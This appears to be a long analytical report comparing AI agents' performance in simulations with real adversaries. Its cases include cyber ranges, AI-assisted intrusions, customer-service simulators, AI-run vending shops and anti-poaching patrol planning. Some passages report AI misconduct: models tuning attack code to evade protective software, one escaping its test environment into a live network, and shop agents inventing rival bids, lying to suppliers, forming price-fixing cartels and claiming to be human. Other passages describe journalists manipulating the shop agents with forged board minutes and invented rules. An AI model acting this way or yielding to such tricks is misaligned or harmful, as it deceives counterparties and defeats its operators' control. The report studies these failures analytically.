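The results for the two test networks come from the most effective placement. In the enterprise exercise, the defender also slowed the attacker by a factor of three. The starting figures of 100% somewhat overstate the attacker's ability, because it captured only 41% of the flags across eight test networks without defenders.

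These large drops combine two effects. A defender can repair a weak machine before the attack arrives, which would work just as well if the defender then did nothing more, and it can also react to the attacker's behaviour by spotting an intruder and cutting it off. A third test, in which the defender made its repairs and then left, would separate the two effects. Zero Energy was close to such a network because it was well secured but unwatched, and both Astra models still got through it. Repairs alone might therefore protect a network much less against these models than against the attacker in this experiment.

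Another problem is that the researchers scored only the attacker's progress, so a defender could score well by shutting down machines that the organisation needs. Some of the trained defenders did this on the Swedish network.

The experiment also showed that detecting an attack is not enough to stop it. In the enterprise exercise, a smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times as fast as the leading model. But it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the network, and the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

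Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult because any advance in AI will help both sides equally. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. On the test networks, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but matched a leading model as a defender, so another model could be much better at attack than at defence. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders, at least for now, because autonomous defence isn't mature enough to rely on.

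### Protective software and decoys

Networks with antivirus programs and similar tools fall between undefended networks and those with human defenders, because the tools react to an attack but follow rules that the attacker can probe. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes such tools in some of its eight emulated company networks, which contain 156 machines in total. Some networks also have honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to attract intruders. Separate tasks test whether a model can break into web applications, using 110 weaknesses in 15 real programs.

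GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, did best of the six systems tested. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through an internal network from a first foothold. With more detailed hints, including specific known weaknesses, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. At least some of its failures therefore came from not finding a way through, and would have happened even without any defences.

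Some systems altered their attack code until it got past the protective software, much as the Go adversary did to KataGo on a larger scale. They also triggered honeypots (decoys set up to detect intruders) and left other warning signs. Ordinary staff have no reason to touch a honeypot, so an alert from one is far more likely to be genuine than most alerts. On a network with human defenders, a single mistake of this kind could end the attack.

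The 31.7% still doesn't measure success against defenders, because it averages over networks with and without protective software, and even the protected ones mostly test whether a tool can block an attack. A tool is a much easier opponent than a team that can work out what the attacker is trying to do. GPT-5.5 is also older than the models that solved Zero Energy.

### Real intrusions

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack roughly thirty organisations and had breached a few of them. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as the first large-scale espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself.

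If the small number was three, the success rate was 10%. The gap between that and Mythos Preview's 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones doesn't show that defenders stop two thirds of attacks, because the conditions differed in other ways. The model on the range started with access to the network, while the real attackers had to get in. In the real attacks, people also chose the targets and took part in the important decisions. An attack may have failed because security staff stopped it, because Claude could find no weakness in the target, or because Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts. The totals don't show how many attacks failed for each reason or which targets had someone on watch.

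Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't mind which organisation it gets into. With an independent 10% chance at each of 30 targets, the probability of at least one success is 96%. An attacker who needs to get into one particular company would have only the 10% chance.

Government reports give a wider view. *How to Slow Down Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (gHale, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving AI attack tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A list of incidents leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and many that failed at once, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

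The NCSC has also seen a marked rise in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency finds that the tools work fast and search exhaustively but are noisy and therefore easy to detect. This is some evidence that range tests that ignore alerts overstate the tools' ability. Because the tools are widely available, defenders can also run them on their own networks to learn what traces they leave, much as the Go researchers practised against a frozen copy of KataGo. The NCSC warns that defenders may lose this advantage if developers make the tools quieter.

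### Why a real network can be easier than a range

A missing defender makes a range too easy for an attacker, but other omissions make it too hard. Zero Energy has no cloud services, none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in most organisations, and no real users whose passwords an attacker might steal or guess. It is also small, which gives the attacker less to search but fewer ways in. Experts also reviewed its security, and many organisations have never had such a review.

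The weaknesses attackers find in practice are often mundane. The NCSC says that the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. An exposed access key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI can now find it in minutes.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. At least one case was more sophisticated. Booz Allen Hamilton describes a July incident in which a model found previously unknown weaknesses, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

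A range also fixes the target in advance, whereas a criminal can try hundreds of organisations and concentrate on the weakest. For this kind of attacker, success on The Last Ones may be a fair guide to real-world success or even an underestimate, because some company probably has worse security and nobody reading the alerts. The results may not apply to a bank with security analysts working overnight, because none of these tests put a model up against such defenders.

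## Customer service and shop-running agents facing real customers

A language-model agent that handles an airline's customer service has to deal with many ordinary requests, such as changing a booking, and a few customers who want refunds they aren't owed. Developers mostly train and test such agents with another language model playing the customer, although Lee doubts that anyone can simulate work with people well. Researchers have measured how far simulated customers differ from ordinary people. Agents have also run real shops, where some customers tried to cheat them.

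### A language model in the customer's place

Each task in τ-bench, the customer-service tests mentioned earlier, consists of a written instruction, a database of orders or flights, and the company's policies. The simulated customer gets the instruction, which might describe somebody who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent gets the policies and the tools for changing the database, but has to learn what the customer wants by talking with them. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and gives the agent a score of 1 or 0.

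Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train an agent on many such conversations, with the score as the reward. Even if the simulator runs an exact copy of the booking software, which makes ε_phys zero, ε_opp can still be large.

### 451 people on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The participants received the same instructions as a simulated customer and chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

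They summarised each model's likeness to people in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six parts:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

D1 to D4 cover the customer's communication style, way of giving information, way of asking for clarification, and reaction to errors. Each is an average over several habits, such as using polite words. If the model shows a habit at rate M and people show it at rate H, the score for that habit is

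100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the rates are equal. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's messages, for a score of about 48.

ECE measures how much the agent's success rate differs between simulated and real customers, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey after the conversation.

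The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, below 100 because the groups differ. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8B, a small model fine-tuned to imitate users, scored much lower.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
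| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Whole index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much older and weaker model, scored 74.7.

### Four differences in behaviour

The largest difference was in style. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of real customers' messages but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

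Real customers also give less information at a time. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish the task, while GPT-4o took three.

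Simulated customers also express uncertainty too often or too rarely, depending on the model. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B hedged in only 3.0%. It also sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

When something goes wrong, people tend to complain or repeat themselves, while simulated customers look for a way round the problem. In a task about adding bags to a New York to Chicago trip, one participant twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing the right booking number and asked the agent to add three bags to a different trip anyway. Phrases that signalled a change of approach appeared in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages and 8.4% of people's. The researchers counted these phrases anywhere in a conversation, so the rates don't show that an agent's mistake provoked them.

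### The effect on measured success

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%, so an agent tested only on simulated customers could look up to 14 points better than it is. With this many conversations, chance would explain only a few of those points. Phan and colleagues report the same 63.6% for real people, so the two papers may well share their human conversations, and it would be a mistake to count them as independent evidence.

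Some of the gap may come from how τ-bench scores the agent. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that the check marked as successes. A participant who forgot a detail of the instruction could leave satisfied even though the database was in the wrong state, and a language model playing the customer is probably less likely to forget. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to screen out poor role-playing, but it agreed with a researcher's judgement in only 43 of 51 test cases.

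To make the simulated customer behave more like a person, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%.

The participants were playing a part, and nothing suggests any were hostile. Some tasks had them request things that company policy forbids, but they gained nothing from a refund in τ-bench. The study therefore measures an error about ordinary, indifferent people, not exploitability. A customer who keeps the refund has a reason to lie about a broken parcel, try a second story if the first fails, and tell friends which one worked.

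### Training with a more realistic user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes an experiment on whether better simulated users produce better assistants. The researchers trained several copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user between copies. Two other language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward.

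The main comparison used four kinds of simulated user, all built from the same model with 14 billion parameters. The simplest was the model instructed to play a user. The second started from a real person's opening message, and the third was given a personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth was fine-tuned on the human messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. This fine-tuning anchors the simulator to human behaviour, much as the penalty for unusual play did in Diplomacy.

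The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, by comparing each reply with a checklist.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play from a real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with a personality | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

WildBench probably favors the fine-tuned simulator, because its tasks come from the same source as the simulator's training data. In a separate study, 283 people talked to the assistants and chose between them. They preferred the assistant trained with plain role-play to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the training had no detectable benefit, even though the assistant had learned to earn higher rewards from its training partner. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned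 simulator did modestly better, winning 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with plain role-play.

On WildBench, training with the fine-tuned simulated user helped most with open-ended work. In creative writing, the assistant trained this way met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist than the one trained with plain role-play. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding, as one would expect if those tasks depend mainly on finding a right answer.

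Increasing the fine-tuned simulated user from 14 to 32 billion parameters also raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it, from 68.4% to 75.0% against the untrained assistant. Using larger models for the role-playing users hardly helped.

These results seem to conflict with UserLM-8B's low score on Zhou and colleagues' index, since the fine-tuned user simulator in this experiment was trained in much the same way. The likely explanation is that the two simulators had different jobs. On τ-bench, a simulated customer has to stick to detailed instructions about a particular order, and small fine-tuned models are bad at this. All four such models produced lower success rates than people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty playing the role. In open conversation, a simulator that plays a particular person badly can still accustom the assistant to the way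 people write. If so, the index is a poor guide for choosing a simulator to train with.

### A simulated vending machine

Customers have more to gain from misleading an agent when it runs a shop. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, first studied such agents in simulation. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is the money it has at the end. According to TechFeed, a run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Epoch AI notes that this version added hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

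TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 held the record as of early August, with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs, which designed the test, estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. The record is about 18% of that, but the comparison is rough because the $63,000 is an estimate of what is possible.

Claude Opus 5 made some of its money by inventing rival bids in negotiations with suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another Claude model that lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. In a version of Vending-Bench where agents run competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, slightly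 behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

The hostile suppliers in Vending-Bench use only the tricks their designers thought of, just as the set Σ in adversarial training contains only the attacks its designers anticipated. An agent that bluffs suppliers and fixes prices in the simulation may therefore still be fooled by real customers, since an office full of engineers can think of many tricks the designers missed.

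### Project Vend, first phase

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop. It chose what to stock, set prices and took requests from staff over Slack, a workplace chat program. People restocked the shop. Al-Sibai reports that the first phase lasted about a month. The shop lost money, and Anthropic charted the losses without giving a total.

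Some of the losses came from customers who bargained. Staff talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes, then used those codes to argue for lower prices on other orders. It also gave some items away for free, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when 99% of its customers worked there. Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced that it would end the discounts, but resumed them within days.

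Claudius also made mistakes that nobody had pushed it into. It told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sold online for $15 for all six. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a day or so it insisted that it was a person, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

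The largest single loss belongs partly in both groups. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. The customers created the demand, but Claudius set its prices without looking up the cost.

The Claude agent running the shop refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it agreed to discounts. The likely reason is that developers had trained it to refuse dangerous requests but not discounts. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

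Andon Labs was running similar shops elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, all managed by agents that took customers' requests over Slack.

### Project Vend, second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, December 2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. It again gives a chart but no total, and the phases are not clearly separated.

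Anthropic credits fixed procedures with much of the improvement. Claudius had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, so its prices went up and its delivery promises became more realistic. It could now always see what it had paid for an item. It could also collect payment before placing an order, and it had software for tracking customers and suppliers. A separate agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit.

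Most of these changes deal with ordinary errors. To reduce leniency toward customers, Anthropic added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive and required its approval for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it denied, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

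That can easily be a bad trade. Suppose a snack costs the shop $1 and sells for $2. A 25% discount cuts the profit from $1 to 50 cents, while a refund to a customer who has eaten the snack loses the shop $1. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash, its chief executive. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so a story that fooled one had a good chance of fooling the other. Cash also made its own mistakes. In one message to Claudius, it subtracted $2,649.20 from $15,000 and got $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little.

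Better prompts helped to reduce unwise discounts, but so did customer fatigue. Anthropic says that its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing for deals. If customers' behavior changes at the same time as the agent's policy, a better result doesn't show how much the policy improved.

Staff also tried other tricks. One claimed that a whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", then proposed changing this to "Big Mihir", after a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted the votes without evidence and announced that Mihir was now the chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars for less than their market value. Both agents were also ready to sign an engineer's proposed contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until somebody mentioned that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. That mistake looks like ignorance of an obscure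 law, whether or not the engineer meant it as a trick.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

Late in 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop over three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, wrote an account that also appears in To Vima. The machine had no sensors or locks, so payment depended on customers' honesty.

The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed the rules while it had only a few customers. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing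 purposes", some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it turned down requests for lower prices and special orders. Long came back with a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, and with false board minutes saying the board had suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again. Stern describes the business as bankrupt but gives no separate loss for the second version.

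Nearly all of this came from human pressure, but Claudius also made ordinary errors, such as telling a journalist that it had left cash beside the machine. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that a long history of messages may have filled the model's working memory, making it lose track of its goals. That may have contributed, but an agent that can't tell real board minutes from forged ones could be fooled even in a short conversation. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team behind the project, said that the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude.

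The second version of the shop-running agent had largely stopped losing money at Anthropic, but within two weeks in the newsroom it was giving everything away. Its customers there were new to it, competitive and good at getting people to talk. The earlier profits were real, but they were weak evidence of how the shop would do with different people.

The newsroom also shows why an average success rate can mislead. If each attempt to talk an agent into free goods has a 1% chance of working and 70 people try ten times each, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.9%. On τ-bench, one bad conversation in 495 lowers the agent's score by 0.2 percentage points, but in the newsroom, Barry's success made everything free for everybody. A minimum price built into the checkout would have limited the damage no matter what anyone told Claudius.

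### A shop and a café in 2026

Andon Labs' office experiment led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

In April 2026, an agent called Luna opened Andon Market in San Francisco with $100,000 and a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a local report from September, which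 found no customers in the shop and that it was losing money fast.

A café in Stockholm opened the same month, with an agent called Mona in charge and people making the coffee. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first and had a budget of $21,000. It arranged the electricity, found suppliers and got a permit for outdoor seating. By mid-May, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of the budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Andon Labs hoped that much of that money had gone on one-off setup costs.

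None of the café's known mistakes were caused by customers trying to trick Mona. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it also bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in the model's working memory. Better tools had reduced the same kind of bad record-keeping at Anthropic.

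Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model, but the café still isn't profitable. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

The newer agents had so few customers that hardly anybody tried to swindle them, so the lack of swindles doesn't show that they are harder to fool. The two businesses do show that an agent can fail among honest people, because it forgets what it has ordered or because not enough people want what it sells. Vending-Bench can test an agent's memory over a simulated year, but its designers have to assume how many customers will turn up.

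None of these trials cleanly measures the gap between simulated and real shopkeeping, because the models, goods and amounts of money differed. Digital clones, which Andon Labs has started to use, could help. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Andon Labs copies the state of a real business into a simulation and runs the agent from there, so it can repeat the same situation many times. This should also make it harder for an agent to notice that it is being tested. The stock, accounts and old messages come from the real business, but the people who wrote those messages can't reply to anything new the agent does, so something else has to play the customers.

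## Anti-poaching patrols planned against modelled poachers

Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia covers 4,300 square kilometres, and in late 2018 it had 72 rangers. Poachers there hide wire snares in the undergrowth and return later to collect the catch. The rangers have to guess where the snares are, while the poachers can learn where the rangers usually go. If researchers could predict how poachers choose their sites, rangers could plan patrols around those choices instead of preparing equally for everything a poacher might do.

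### Security games

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, define a security game as one in which the defender moves first. Rangers commit to a pattern of patrols, such as visiting the river on 60% of days and the forest on the other 40%. Poachers observe the pattern and pick a site, without knowing where the rangers will be on a particular day. If rangers cover site i with probability xᵢ, a poacher's expected gain there is

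Uᵢ = xᵢPᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the reward for succeeding and Pᵢ is the penalty for running into a patrol.

Early programs of this kind, which scheduled guards at airports among other places, planned for a perfectly rational attacker, who always plays a best response. In the quantal response model, people usually choose well but make mistakes, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. They choose site i with probability

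qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ).

If λ is zero they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach perfect rationality. (The λ in the Diplomacy programs worked the other way round, with larger values giving more human play.)

### A patrol for two sites

Suppose two unpatrolled sites are worth 3 and 2 to a poacher. A rational poacher always picks the first, but one with λ = 1 picks it with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73%.

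The example now adds one team of rangers, which visits one of the two sites each day. A poacher who picks the same site gets nothing. If the team visits the first site with probability x, a poacher gains 3(1 − x) on average at the first site and 2x at the second. The park values the animals differently. The first site has common antelope, so the park loses 1 if a poacher succeeds there, while the second has a rare cat, so the park loses 5.

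Against a rational poacher, the team should visit the first site just under 60% of the time. Both sites are then worth about 1.2 to the poacher, with the first slightly better, so the poacher always goes there and the park loses only 0.4 a day on average. But a poacher with λ = 1 goes to each of two nearly equal sites about half the time. The rare cat is unguarded on 60% of days, so the park loses 1.7 a day. The best patrol against this poacher visits the first site only about 22% of the time.

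| Share of days at the first site | Loss to a rational poacher | Loss to a poacher with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 60% | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| 22% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last row shows the maximin plan, which limits the loss to 0.83 whatever the poacher does. It does nearly as well here as the plan built on quantal response, so a model of the poacher has to be quite accurate before a plan based on it is better than the maximin plan.

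### Do people choose this way?

Yang and colleagues tested the two models with an online game based on Los Angeles airport, which has eight terminals. Players knew that three of the game's eight gates had guards, and they saw each gate's reward, penalty and probability of being guarded. They chose one gate to attack and earned or lost a cent per point. The game used seven sets of rewards and penalties, and 80 to 91 people played against each guard plan.

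The plans built on quantal response beat the plan for a rational attacker by a statistically significant margin in six of the seven sets, and beat maximin in all seven. In one set, about 10% of players attacked a gate with a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10. Some of the competing plans had left that gate almost unguarded on the assumption that nobody would attack it.

A later method called MATCH did better than quantal response without modelling the attacker's choices in detail. It limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker departs from the rational choice. In response, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, changed what the players in the quantal response model care about, from expected gain to a simple weighted sum of the guard probability, the reward and the penalty. The new model's predictions fitted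 people's choices in 51 of 100 test games, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

Their experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. In the main comparison, which covered 22 sets of rewards and penalties, the plan based on the new model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and significantly worse in one. Much of that lead came from MATCH's settings. After the researchers tuned MATCH and gave it the same weighted sum, the new model's plan did better in five sets and MATCH in three, with no clear winner in the other 14.

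Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, because online workers may be poor stand-ins for real attackers. The experts played more rationally, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for the online workers. But the plan based on the new model still beat the plan for a rational attacker in all 22 sets, 19 of them by a significant margin. Assuming perfect rationality was a mistake even against professionally trained people, at least in a game that takes a few minutes.

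### Players who come back the next week

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people found out only at the end whether they had succeeded, so they had no results to learn from while playing. For *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) ran a poaching game over five rounds and several weeks. Players placed a snare on a map of 25 squares, nine of which had rangers. After each round, the researchers fitted a model to the players' choices, worked out a new patrol plan and invited the same people back. Between 42 and 49 people started each version, and an average of 38 finished.

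The players adapted. About 75% of those who had succeeded attacked a similar square in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. Existing models accounted for where people had attacked but not whether the attack had worked.

The first patrol plan was always maximin, because there were no earlier choices to learn from. In the second round, plans based on each of the three existing models tested did significantly worse than keeping maximin. On one map, the plan based on Nguyen and colleagues' model, adjusted for how people perceive probabilities, scored −5.26, while maximin scored −0.18. The model behind the early version of PAWS, the anti-poaching system later used in Uganda and Cambodia, did worst over the five rounds.

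Kar and colleagues found that the cause was a lack of variety in the data rather than a lack of data. The first plan had shown players only a narrow range of patrol probabilities, so the models had to extrapolate to predict how people would respond to probabilities outside that range. This is a small-scale example of the Lucas critique, because each new patrol plan put the players in a situation that the old data didn't cover. Before the adjustment for perceived probabilities, the fitted model implied that poachers were attracted to well-guarded squares. The best plan against such poachers would always guard the same squares and leave the rest unguarded.

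The researchers' own model, SHARP, raises the predicted appeal of squares similar to those where attacks have succeeded and lowers it where they have failed. The adjustment is small after the first round and grows as the players meet more kinds of patrol. SHARP beat the other models in every round after the first and avoided the heavy early loss. The researchers could therefore model people who adapt, at least when they had set the rewards and told every player the exact odds of meeting a ranger. Real rangers don't know what a site is worth to a poacher. In Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020), the researcher Laure Joanny points out that some people poach to feed themselves or to protest against local rules.

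### Predictions from patrol records

PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) began in 2014 with a model descended from quantal response. Its developers later moved to more general statistical methods, according to *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The field trials in Uganda and Cambodia therefore tested whether past records predict where rangers will find poaching, rather than testing quantal response.

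In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) describe a system that learns from about three years of records to predict whether rangers will find signs of poaching in each one-kilometre square of a park during the next two- or three-month period. For each square, the system gets fixed facts such as slope, animal density and distance to rivers, roads and villages. It also gets the distance rangers patrolled there in the previous period, in case patrols scare poachers off.

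Signs of poaching appear in only 14.3% of the records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and 0.36% of those from Srepok. A snare is certain evidence of poaching, but a patrol that finds nothing may have missed one. PAWS therefore combines several predictors that keep every record of a snare but ignore different amounts of the weakest evidence. One might leave out squares where rangers walked less than a kilometre and found nothing, and another might leave out those where they walked less than three.

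### High-risk and low-risk areas

PAWS had first been tested in Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, where rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas the system had picked. That test had no control group, and Xu and colleagues call it inconclusive. A second test there compared high-risk with low-risk areas. It lasted eight months according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020) and five according to Kong and colleagues.

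The tests in Murchison Falls and Srepok were more thorough. Xu and colleagues chose areas that rangers had seldom visited, so that the system's predictions couldn't be right just by matching what was already known. They sorted the areas into high, medium and low predicted risk and sent rangers to all three without telling them the risk levels. The Murchison Falls test ran for five months from November 2017, and the one in Srepok for four months from December 2018. These are the squares where rangers found poaching, out of those they patrolled.

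| Predicted risk | Murchison Falls | Srepok |
|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 21 of 64 (33%) |
| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | None |

The differences are statistically significant in both parks, but the evidence from Srepok is better. In Murchison Falls, rangers walked about 5 kilometres in each high-risk square and 2 to 2.5 in the others, perhaps because they already had a good idea of where to look. For every 100 kilometres walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk squares and 10.4 medium-risk ones. This comparison slightly understates PAWS's performance, because a square counts only once however many snares it contains. Still, some of the system's apparent success there came from rangers searching high-risk squares more. In the first two months at Srepok, rangers covered similar distances in all three kinds of square and found poaching in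 14 high-risk squares, 5 medium-risk ones and no low-risk ones.

Rangers at Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. PAWS can't be credited with the whole increase, because only a third of the areas Xu and colleagues chose for the Srepok test were high-risk. The comparison also relies on past averages, which Xu and colleagues criticise in the first Ugandan test.

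The tests also left out PAWS's planning of patrol routes and covered only its predictions of risk. Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty in those predictions when planning routes improved detection by 30% on average. They calculated that figure from the system's own predictions, and no ranger walked the routes to check it.

### How rangers use PAWS now

Those tests are more than seven years old. PAWS has since become part of SMART, a program that rangers use to record patrols. In 2021, WCS's *SMART Technology Transforms Conservation* announced a trial version of the prediction tool in SMART 7. SMART's programme manager, Monica Harris, later described visiting a Belize reserve with the developers. Rangers found hunting bait and illegal logging during a patrol that covered some of the predicted high-risk areas, though they already knew some of these areas well. Poachers there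 use guns rather than snares, which the developers said brought new challenges.

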